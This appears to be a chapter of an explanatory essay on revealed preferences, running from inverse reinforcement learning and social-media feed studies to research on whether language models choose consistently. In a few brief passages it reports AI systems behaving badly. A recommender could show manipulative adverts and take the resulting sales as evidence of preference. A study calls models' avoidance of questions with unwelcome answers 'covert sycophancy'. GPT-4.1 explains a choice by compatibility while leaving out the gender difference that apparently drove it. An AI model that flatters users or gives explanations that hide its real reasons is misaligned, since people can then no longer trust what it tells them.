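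Computer scientists ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. Most inverse methods assume that the person chooses perfectly or makes only random errors like those in the logit model.

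Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and includes all her biases and errors. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

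p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Suppose that our drinker takes coffee when she can, hot chocolate if there is no coffee, and water if there is neither. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Reward from coffee | Reward from hot chocolate | Reward from water | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the drink with the highest reward |
| Anti-planner | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward |
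| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list and ignores rewards |

All three predict the same choice from every menu, though the planner and the anti-planner have opposite goals. Adding drinks to the menu doesn't help distinguish them. If she chooses mint tea over coffee, the tea must be worth more than 1 to the planner and less than −1 to the anti-planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

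The difference matters when a machine has to fetch her a drink. It should bring coffee if she is a planner, and water if she is an anti-planner, since she would then have always wanted water but never chosen it. Either drink might be the worst possible one, 2 below the best. The machine can limit the loss to 1 by bringing hot chocolate, but it still won't have learned what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

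When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A programmer can turn the planner into the anti-planner by putting a minus sign in front of the rewards and another inside the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long, however complicated the person is. The habit explanation is close to the shortest possible, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains little else.

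A sensible account of a real person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. When the digits of a social security number affect what people will pay, for instance, it would have to give the size of the effect for both chocolates and wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account would be longer but don't prove it, and the length of a program depends partly on the language it is written in. The argument about minus signs is stronger. It requires only a language in which minus signs are short, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

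### Ways round the problem

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". One might be that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy, which is enough to rule out the anti-planner.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the defining challenge for economists who work with data. Identification is the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Economists deal with this problem by making assumptions and looking for natural experiments. Kőszegi and Rabin, for example, assumed that people like money equally whether a coin lands heads or tails.

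But a wrong assumption about how people make mistakes can lead to badly wrong conclusions about their values. Suppose a man sincerely wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every day for a year. An observer who assumes that people make only random mistakes will take each cigarette as further evidence that the man wants to smoke, and will become more confident of this as the year goes on.

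Watching people in many settings helps to a degree. If a person chooses perfectly, observing her in enough environments reveals her reward function, apart from differences of scale that don't affect her choices, but it may not if she makes systematic mistakes. The decaffeinated coffee test could distinguish our drinker from her coffee-loving sister, whose daily choices were identical, but only because we assumed that people stop buying a drink once it no longer gives them what they wanted. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend relying on choices people make in situations where a particular mistake is unlikely.

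Evidence about how a person's mind reaches a choice can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens would beat it, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice may stay in because she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his manner that he has the four tens, and want him to win. For this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first need to know which part of the procedure stands for her chance of winning, which is also a problem of interpretation.

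The result is a serious obstacle for a machine that starts with no assumptions about people. For the rest of us, it matters mainly when two reasonable sets of assumptions disagree. If our drinker says she wants to cut down on coffee but buys as much as ever, she may mean it and lack self-control, or she may be happy with her coffee and be saying what her doctor wants to hear. Both explanations are plausible and fit her purchases.

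### What is a preference?

Some economists would say that choices show nothing about a person's values beyond the choices themselves. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in revealed-preference theory, a preference ordering is only a formal way to represent choices.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that economic models predict choices and make no claims about the mind or brain, so evidence from brain scans can't refute them. On their account, economists use "welfare" to mean what people would choose, which helps explain why some institutions last and others don't. The planner and the anti-planner would then have the same preferences, because they make the same choices.

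Kőszegi and Rabin call such views extreme. They treat beliefs and utility as real mental states, and they think some officials want to serve people's values even when people's choices don't reflect those values. A theory that equates preference with choice can't help these officials.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a preference is a mental attitude, an overall judgement based on everything the person thinks is relevant to comparing two options. Choices come from preferences and beliefs together, so they can't simply be preferences. One of his examples is Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. Romeo chooses death when a life with her is available, but he doesn't prefer death to that life.

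Johanna Thoma published a qualified defence of the behavioural view in 2021. She accepts that economists have to describe options as the chooser sees them. Romeo, for example, thought he was choosing between poison and life without Juliet. Such descriptions depend on some facts about the mind, but she argues that once economists have described the options correctly, they can still treat a preference as a pattern of choice among them.

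Thoma's position seems good enough for forecasting how much coffee people will buy, but it is less useful for finding out what they value. The polite boy's choice would make sense if we redescribed his option as "taking the small apple and being polite". But to do that, we would already have to know that he cared about manners, which we couldn't have learned from his choice of apple.

### Welfare when tastes are learned

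Even if we know exactly what someone wants, we may not know what is good for her, because she may have come to want it for bad reasons. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preference formation" for cases where people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without realising that this is why.

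Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with preferences learned from experience. A preference formed by trying both options should survive when both are available, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change. Suppose the hot chocolate machine was broken for years and the coffee drinker decided that hot chocolate was for children. If she goes back to it within a week of the repair, her preference for coffee was probably sour grapes. If she tries it again and returns to coffee, her preference looks more like a considered taste. The test isn't conclusive, because years of drinking coffee could have built up consumption capital, and she might now enjoy coffee more only because she couldn't get anything else.

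This question matters more when people have adapted to injustice. IEA's *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* describes Sen's concern that people in oppressive circumstances, such as women in unequal households, may lower their expectations and accept their lot, so that their choices don't reflect their best interests. The IEA is a free-market think tank, and the article's title reflects the obvious objection that this reasoning invites officials to overrule people. Still, one can think a woman's contentment is poor evidence that her marriage is fair without thinking anyone should make her decisions for her. Offering her more options and seeing what she does can help test whether she has lowered her expectations, while leaving the decision to her.

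Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2009 that uses only choices but doesn't require them to be consistent. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. Suppose our drinker picks whichever of coffee and hot chocolate is at the top of the menu, but never picks water if she can have either. Coffee and hot chocolate are then both better for her than water, but neither is ranked above the other. An economist can rank some such pairs by discarding choices made under conditions that clearly misled her, such as a menu with the wrong prices.

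This caution is a virtue, but the approach gives little guidance in the cases people argue about most. Many behavioural economists have gone further and tried to work out what a person would choose if she were free of error. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this assumes a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person and that psychology distorts the agent's wishes. They imagine a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control, he might still feel more like eating cake when he sees it first, and that wouldn't be an error of reasoning. So there may be no "true" preference between cake and fruit for economists to recover.

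This objection is strong for the choice between cake and fruit, but weaker for the coin toss. Someone who thinks tails is due has a false belief, and we can work out what she would choose without it. We have no similar way to tell which arrangement of the cafeteria's food reveals what a customer really wants. Sugden concludes that economists should care less about satisfying preferences and more about giving people opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. His approach avoids having to identify anyone's true preferences, but the cafeteria manager can't use it to decide which food to put at the front.

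### Clicks and wishes

Social media companies face the cafeteria manager's problem, since something has to be at the top of the feed. Their algorithms mostly choose posts they predict a user will click, like, share or reply to, which treats engagement as a revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this inference can go wrong in advertising, where a system could show people manipulative adverts and take the sales as evidence that they really like the products.

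*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

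The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). After reading these tweets, participants also felt worse about their opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

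The comparison feed contained only accounts that people had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference. However, the study is limited because its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers looked at each feed only once.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other side, and less hostile almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. People's stated wishes may be more considered than their clicks, but they don't necessarily lead people to a fairer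 view of their opponents. The result might have been different with a larger pool of tweets, since users may be happy to see civil posts from people they disagree with.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied values more directly in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the posts. A score of 1 would be a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal.

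Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average score of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts did not match people's own, scoring −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose score was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible for the mismatch. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to scored 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X's algorithm is known to have given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If a user argues with a post and the algorithm then shows her more like it, she will have more to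 argue with, and the mismatch could grow.

The researchers haven't tested this explanation with an experiment, and the engagement data came from only 149 people. But following, liking, reposting and replying are all choices, and they matched people's stated values to very different degrees. An algorithm that counts an angry reply as a strong sign of interest may predict the next reply well but infer the opposite of what the user values.

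## Do language models choose consistently?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rank options fairly consistently when the options are very different. Their choices are less consistent when an option improves by small steps, and many models favour an option because of where it appears in the question. When researchers say a model "prefers" something, they usually mean only that it tends to choose it. They can test this on a much larger scale than with people, because a model can answer hundreds of thousands of questions without remembering its earlier answers.

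### Asking for A or B

The usual method is a forced choice between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They gave the model each prompt ten times, since its answers can vary, and swapped the order of the options.

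Suppose a model picks coffee over hot chocolate ten times out of ten when coffee is option A, but only four times out of ten when coffee is option B. Averaged over the two orders, it picks coffee 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who used only one order would conclude either that the model always chooses coffee or that it slightly prefers hot chocolate.

Researchers then turn many such percentages into one score for each option. The Bradley–Terry model is the logit model applied to pairs, so the chance of picking coffee over hot chocolate depends only on the gap between their scores. A computer program looks for the scores that best fit all the choices. A 70 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Some researchers multiply the scores by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which makes that gap 147 points. Mazeika and colleagues used a similar model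 in which the noise follows an ordinary bell curve and can be larger for some options than for others. If the scores also predict choices that weren't used to fit them, a single ranking describes the language model's choices well.

When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever option was labelled A. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Their evidence is that the scores predict choices better after averaging over both orders of the options. But averaging would also help if a model had a bias towards one letter that outweighed its weaker preferences, so the better fit doesn't show that the model is indifferent.

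### The numbers behind a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token at random, with probabilities given by

P(token) = exp(score ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ temperature) for all tokens

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose a model scores "A" 1 point higher than "B" and no other token has a realistic chance. The model then answers "A" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it answers "A" every time.

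Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model, with

utility = score + temperature × noise

The noise is independent for each token and follows the lopsided bell curve of the logit model. The proof starts by fixing the noise for one token and finding the probability that each rival's utility is lower. Multiplying these probabilities together, then averaging over every value the first token's noise could take, gives the formula for the probability of choosing that token.

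Economists have to estimate the fixed part of a person's utility from her choices. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, they can ask once and read the model's scores for the answers "A" and "B". With most proprietary models, they have to ask repeatedly and count the answers.

The same formula applies to every token a model writes, including the next word of a recipe, so the proof doesn't establish that models have stable preferences. The model also assigns the scores to the letters "A" and "B", not to the options they stand for. The scores are evidence of a preference only if an option keeps its advantage when its letter changes or when it appears in a different question.

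### Twelve models choose investments

To test whether language models choose consistently, Buchanan and Foster had twelve of them choose between investment portfolios. Seven were open-weight, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2 and 18 per cent and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10 and 55 per cent. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they had no chance to reason first.

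The researchers showed each pair in both orders and removed the effect of position by calculating

corrected gap = ½ × (A's lead in the first order − A's lead in the swapped order)

Suppose "A" leads by 3 when it stands for a safe portfolio and by 1 when it stands for a risky one. The safe portfolio then has a real advantage of 1, and the letter "A" adds 2 in either case.

A perfectly consistent chooser would score 1 on each test below. The researchers corrected for position in every test except the one with identical portfolios, which measures the effect of position.

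| Test | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|
| A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 for all |
| Choices among three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the other two | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Eleven of the models scored at least 0.95 on the test for cycles. But when the two portfolios were identical, nine models put, on average, more than 95 per cent of the probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm when the portfolios are the same. It could still decide the choice between two portfolios that a model values almost equally.

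The third portfolio was worse than both of the others, so it should have been irrelevant to the choice between them. A language model would score 0.12 if adding the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two about fifteenfold. That violates the logit model, which requires those odds to stay the same, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the language model's ranking has changed. If the odds in favour of a portfolio fall from 30:1 to 2:1, it is still the favourite. The language models' rankings were therefore more stable than the strength of their preferences.

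All twelve models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster summarised their choices with the formula

value = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

where a higher β (beta) means more aversion to risk. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B, made by Alibaba, to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, made by Mistral. Suppose an investor must choose between a 6 per cent return with a standard deviation of 20, and a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 40. With Qwen's β, the safer portfolio is worth 4.6 and the riskier one 6.6. With Ministral's, they are worth 1.0 and −7.9. The two models would therefore tend to invest the same client's money differently, unless the client told them how much risk to take.

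The researchers also fine-tuned a small open model towards a chosen level of risk aversion. The model's choices between new portfolios closely matched the target, and it chose almost equally between identical portfolios, so the bias towards a letter is not inevitable. These results come from single-letter answers about investments and may not hold for models that reason first or for other kinds of choice.

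### Does coherence rise with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on a much wider range of 500 outcomes. The more capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, chose more decisively, and a single set of scores predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. A model answering at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

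GPT-4o's rankings also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them or labelled the options differently. In more capable models, the score of a gamble was closer to the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as economists would expect of a rational chooser.

So few cycles can't be luck, but cycles are easier to avoid when the options are far apart. The drinker whose three drinks were each 1 apart on the logit scale had about a 13 per cent chance of a cycle. With gaps of 3, the chance falls below half a per cent. The outcomes in the study ranged from receiving $10 to a devastating asteroid impact, so many of the comparisons should have been easy. A low rate of cycles shows that a model can rank very different outcomes, but not that it can rank similar ones consistently.

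Finer comparisons matter for the study's most striking claims, which concern how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers of lives:

score = a × ln(number of lives) + b

They then calculated how many lives in each of two countries would have the same score, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. These exchange rates are sensitive to small differences in the scores. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both countries and *b* is 1.15 higher for one of them. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but if the difference in *b* were half as large, it would be about three to one.

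The models also gave stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, since the answers did not affect whether a model received a kayak or whether a person lived or died.

### Ten minutes of happiness and an alligator

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested finer comparisons by changing one option in small steps. They took 100 of the outcomes from the earlier study and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. In one original outcome, a human is happy for ten minutes. In the weakest version, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and in the strongest, the person is happier than ever before.

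The researchers compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If *p*₁ is the proportion of times a model chose the weakest version over the alligator, and *p*₇ the proportion for the strongest, a consistent model should satisfy

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ *p*₃ ≤ *p*₄ ≤ *p*₅ ≤ *p*₆ ≤ *p*₇

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But when they compared each version with a fixed alternative, their likelihood of choosing it rose or stayed level with every improvement in only 59.5 per cent of the sequences. The researchers' slides, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, give an example from the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid. It became less likely to choose the person's happiness over the alligator when the happiness went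 from mild to ordinary, and again when it went from equalling the best moment of the person's life to surpassing it.

A large enough fall in how often the model picks happiness creates a cycle, in which the model would choose the greater happiness over the lesser, the lesser over the alligator, and the alligator over the greater. If the model picks happiness 19 times out of 20 at one step and 18 at the next, there is no cycle, because it still prefers happiness to the alligator at both steps, but the sequence still fails.

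The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chooses the alligator passes. This may have helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, when it reasoned before answering. Its choices changed little from one version to the next, and only 58 per cent of its sequences had a statistically reliable trend, the smallest share of any model, compared with an average of 77.2 per cent.

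The language models were broadly sensitive to the strength of the statements, that is, to how good an outcome was, but many could not apply that judgement reliably at every step. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 80 per cent of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. About 92 per cent of the time, its predictions correctly ranked a trial in which a language model had chosen the varied statement above one in which it had not. When the researchers shuffled the strength labels, the figure fell to 66 per cent.

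The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show no steady improvement with size:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Sequences that pass without reasoning | Sequences that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the model reason first helped at every size, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered another model's score, that of GLM-4.5 Hybrid, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

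The lowest score, 10.1 per cent, came from the base version of GLM-4.5, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. MINT Lab interprets this as support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, from which later training selects. But the researchers read the base model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, so even a tiny drop could make a sequence fail. A curve that never dropped fitted the base model's results as well as it fitted almost any other model's, which suggests that most of the drops were small.

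The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because a model can choose consistently between options that differ greatly in value and still be inconsistent when the options are close. More capable models seem to be better at the easy comparisons, but the evidence that they are better at the hard ones is much weaker.

### A budget for moral opinions

Economists' standard test of consistency, GARP, needs prices and budgets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that in 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks, each with only two goods, and found that its efficiency scores averaged above 0.997, higher than people's. The paper also cites later work in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it much less consistent.

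Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to moral opinions. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, the model had to choose from up to 100 sets of answers with the same weighted total. In one round, for example, points of agreement with the first statement might count double, and the total had to be 12. The model could answer 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3, or give up one point on each of the last four statements to gain two on the first, answering 3, 1, 2, 1 and 2. In other rounds the weights applied to disagreement, so the models faced many different trade-offs.

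Seror compared each model's efficiency score with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers facing the same options. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95 per cent of the random choosers, and two beat 99 per cent. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have reached the 95 per cent mark, so some of the models were probably choosing systematically. But most were not clearly better than chance. The seven included a version of Llama 3.2 with only a billion parameters, which is tiny for a language model, so a model didn't have to be highly capable to pass.

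Some models failed for uninteresting reasons. Several always chose "Option 1", and since the options appeared in random order, this amounted to choosing at random. A Mistral model explained one answer by writing, "This is just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences." A model with firm opinions could also fail because the answers it favoured weren't among the 100 offered. Seror adds that a model could pass by imitating the moral views in its training text, and that its survey answers may not match what it does elsewhere.

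The budget in this test is also only an analogy. A shopper who buys a pastry has less money left for coffee, but a model that agrees with one moral statement gives something up only because the rules of the test require it.

### Choosing a task and doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to real choices by having 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words alphabetically. Three kinds of task were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms).

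Among tasks that needed similar amounts of text, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. For the nine models that always reasoned before answering, this difference grew with capability (correlation 0.83). For the nine that never did, the correlation was 0.58, which could more easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions were real ones from Quora. The researchers estimated how much each feature of a question affected its Elo score, holding the other features constant. The last column of the table converts each effect into the probability that a model would choose a question with that feature over an otherwise equally attractive one.

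| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call models' avoidance of questions with unwelcome answers "covert sycophancy", because a model that avoids these questions never has to choose between honesty and pleasing the user. This interpretation is plausible, but the models themselves judged which features each question had, and they often disagreed. Questions with unwelcome answers may also share some other quality that the researchers didn't measure.

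The researchers wrote some questions to match what models produce when they can write about anything. Models nearly always favoured these questions, which tended to invite reflection on abstract subjects. In a third experiment, with tasks from real occupations, models favoured professional and scientific work and avoided real estate, but they agreed with one another less than they did about questions.

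Position often mattered as much as content. The researchers randomised the order and added a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds of choosing the first option = first option's score − second option's score + position bias

On the occupational tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, which means that between two equally attractive tasks, the odds of it choosing the first were 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points, or about 40 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases, averaging about 100 points.

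A bias that large hides real preferences. Without the bias, a model would choose an option with a 204-point advantage 76 per cent of the time. With Llama's bias, it would choose that option almost every time it came first and about 1 per cent of the time it came second, or 51 per cent of the time overall. The researchers can correct for the bias, but they have little information left to estimate the preference.

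More capable models again produced fewer cycles. For the questions, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67, and −0.60 after the researchers excluded models with strong position biases. For the occupational tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Does a model have anything at stake?

Wang and colleagues argue that their models revealed preferences rather than just stating them, because each model had to do the work it chose. They compare this to experiments in which people choose more honestly because they will receive what they pick. The children in Oregon, for example, got the crisps and juice they had circled.

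The comparison is only partly convincing. A choice has a stake if something follows from it and the chooser is better or worse off as a result. The experiments on tedium and questions meet the first condition, since a model that chose to sort 160 words had to start sorting them. The occupational tasks meet it less well, because the models did little of the work. The researchers cut them off after 300 tokens, and the prompt mentioned reference files that they would receive only later. The models didn't know about the cut-off, so it couldn't have influenced their choices.

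It is much less clear that sorting 160 words leaves a model worse off than sorting 80. A longer task bores people and takes time they could spend on something else. A model might be worse off if it is averse to tedium, but the experiment is supposed to find out whether it is. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models experience anything, and say that they use "preference" only to describe behaviour. On that definition, a model can have preferences even if no outcome is better or worse for it.

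The models gave their choice as a letter on the first line and then did the work. When a model doesn't reason first, the probability of each letter depends only on the prompt, so the work comes too late to affect the choice. A person also picks a snack before eating it, but she has learned from eating other snacks which ones she likes. A model's closest equivalent is its training, and these experiments didn't train the models further.

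The apparent dislike of tedium could also be a tendency to avoid mistakes, learned in training. The tedious tasks all had right answers, unlike the creative ones, so a model with this tendency would have more reason to convert five temperatures instead of ten than to write fewer metaphors. Wang and colleagues compared tasks of similar length, which doesn't rule this out. They could test it with tedious work that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list.

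Requiring the model to do the task it picks is still better than asking about kayaks, because a model could face that choice in use. If a company lets an AI system pick its own tasks from a queue, these results give some reason to expect that it will put off the tedious ones. To test whether the work itself matters, researchers could offer the same pairs of tasks with and without the instruction to complete one. A difference in the choices would mean that the prospect of doing the work affects them, though the researchers would still have to find out why. If there were no difference, requiring the work would make the choice more realistic without giving the model any more stake in it.

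## Do an AI system's choices reveal its values?

People usually work harder for something they want. If a language model's rankings of outcomes reflect what it values, offering it a highly ranked outcome should improve its work, but the most direct test so far found no such effect. In other experiments, models' choices often didn't match the principles and reasons they gave. A model's choices still help predict what it will do in similar tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of what, if anything, it cares about.

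### Working for a prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or some number of another species. They fitted a ranking for each model in each of four areas: animals, countries, religions and political policies. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

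The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers gave each model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which piece was better without being told about the funding.

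Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the work done for the higher-ranked prize 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The panel could detect better work, though. It preferred the work 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers added a plea about how important the competition was and how well the model had to do, and 61.2 per cent of the time when they told the model it was a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one.

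On the logit scale, the 76.8 per cent for the plea corresponds to a gap of 1.20, and the 51.2 per cent for prizes to a gap of 0.05. The true figure for prizes could plausibly be as high as 53.6 per cent, but that would still be a gap of only 0.14, about an eighth of the gap for the plea.

### Why the prizes made no difference

The models could have written better essays, since they did so when asked to. The prizes also didn't seem too small. Larger gaps between the two prizes had no more effect than smaller ones, and models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than in a competition with no stated prize. Letting them reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

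The models may not have believed the offer, since it is hard to take seriously a sponsor who will save 1,000 people from a terminal illness in return for a good essay. In an online discussion of the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a reader commented that it is hard to make a writing task realistic when human lives are at stake. The person who replied agreed, and added that more explicit prompts would reveal what the researchers wanted, which models would certainly notice.

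The models' response to harmful prizes is some evidence that they did not completely disbelieve the offers. When winning would fund something harmful, the panel preferred a model's work to work done for no stated prize only 40.5 per cent of the time. But the models may have learned in training to respond badly to any mention of harm, whether or not they believe it. Researchers could make the offer more credible by paying a real charity and letting the model check that earlier payments had gone through.

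A simpler explanation is that the rankings describe how models answer questions about outcomes and don't affect how hard they work. But someone can have a real preference that doesn't affect the quality of their work. A nurse may like some patients more than others and give them all the same care. Developers train models to be helpful whoever benefits, which could similarly keep a model's preferences from affecting its work.

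If that is the explanation, the rankings should matter more in tasks that leave room for judgement. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks. But asking which charity deserves a donation is close to asking which outcome is better, so the match on advice may show only that models answer similar questions similarly.

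Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most capable models, which might behave differently. In the models they tested, these rankings seem unlikely to work like a person's goals during everyday writing tasks.

### Stated principles and actual choices

Researchers have also compared the principles that models endorse with what they choose in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it answered yes. In a story about a self-driving car about to hit five people, it chose to swerve and hit one person instead, but it wouldn't swerve if that meant hitting two. The researchers measured such gaps with

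deviation = difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows it

A model that always endorses a principle but follows it 63 per cent of the time has a deviation of 0.37. The average deviation across 23 topics was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these gaps may exist because the questions were about different things. In one case, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the specific questions, GPT-4.1 was told that it was Peter or Kate and had to say which of two people it liked. It chose the better-looking person as Peter and the higher earner as Kate. A model could consistently hold a view about people in general and give Kate different tastes. GPT-4.1's explanation of Kate's choice is more troubling, because it cited compatibility and never mentioned gender,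 although nothing else of substance had changed.

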